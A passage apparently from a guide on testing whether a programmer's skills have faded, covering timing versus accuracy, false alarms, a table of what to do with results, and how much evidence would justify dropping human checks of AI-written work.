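Timing each problem requires less testing than measuring accuracy. If the programmer takes ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four, the standard error of the average over 20 problems is 4 ÷ √20, or about 0.9 minutes. By the same reasoning as before, an increase to about 12.5 minutes would stand out from chance variation. Timing can also reveal a difference that doesn't show up in accuracy, as it did in the logic-puzzle experiment.

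Measuring time is no substitute for measuring accuracy, because accuracy seems to fade sooner and people can speed up by checking less. Wu and colleagues combined the two by counting correct placements per minute. The programmer could count faults found per hour. Finding 16 faults in 200 minutes is 4.8 an hour, while finding 15 in 260 minutes is 3.5, which is clearly slower even though the number found has hardly changed. Although Wu and colleagues used both accuracy and time, their estimates of how much any one person had improved were still very uncertain.

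Tracking more scores also produces more false alarms. Someone who compares three scores with the baseline four times a year has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one five-problem drop by luck. It is better to choose the most important score beforehand and treat the others as clues.

### Acting on the result

A fall of 25 points is a reasonable standard for concluding that a skill has declined. A smaller fall is enough to justify another practice session, because spending three extra hours is much less serious than having a payment system that no one can repair.

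It also helps to set a passing standard before the test. A programmer on call might need to find 14 of the 20 faults, taking no more than ten minutes on each. Meeting that standard matters more than whether they have slipped a little since last year.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Good enough, and close to the baseline | Keep the routine |
| Good enough, but three or four problems lower | Keep the routine, and bring the next test forward |
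| Not good enough, and the skill is worth keeping | Practise more, mainly on the part that fell |
| Not good enough, and the skill is no longer worth keeping | Let it go |

In the second case, something may still have changed, since, as Trattner points out, a difference that isn't statistically significant leaves the question open. In the third case, halving the gap between sessions is a reasonable start. If the person also did badly on the first test, they may never have had the skill, and worked examples will probably help more than a refresher.

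The separate scores can show that only part of a skill needs attention. A programmer who has become slow at writing functions but still explains code and finds faults well can reasonably stop practising the writing if their job is now to review code.

The planted mistakes can also help with that decision. Suppose the programmer catches six of the ten, and a second AI model catches all ten without rejecting more sound pieces than the programmer does. For mistakes of that kind, the programmer's checking seems to add nothing, so the yearly cost of missed errors (*E* in the earlier calculation) is probably close to zero. There then has to be another reason to keep the skill, such as the programmer needing to work when the models are unavailable.

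Giving up all checking, by people and by other models, would require far more evidence. By Lijo's formula, 20 flawless pieces of AI work in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 14%. Showing that it is below 1% requires about 300 in a row, all of the same kind of work.
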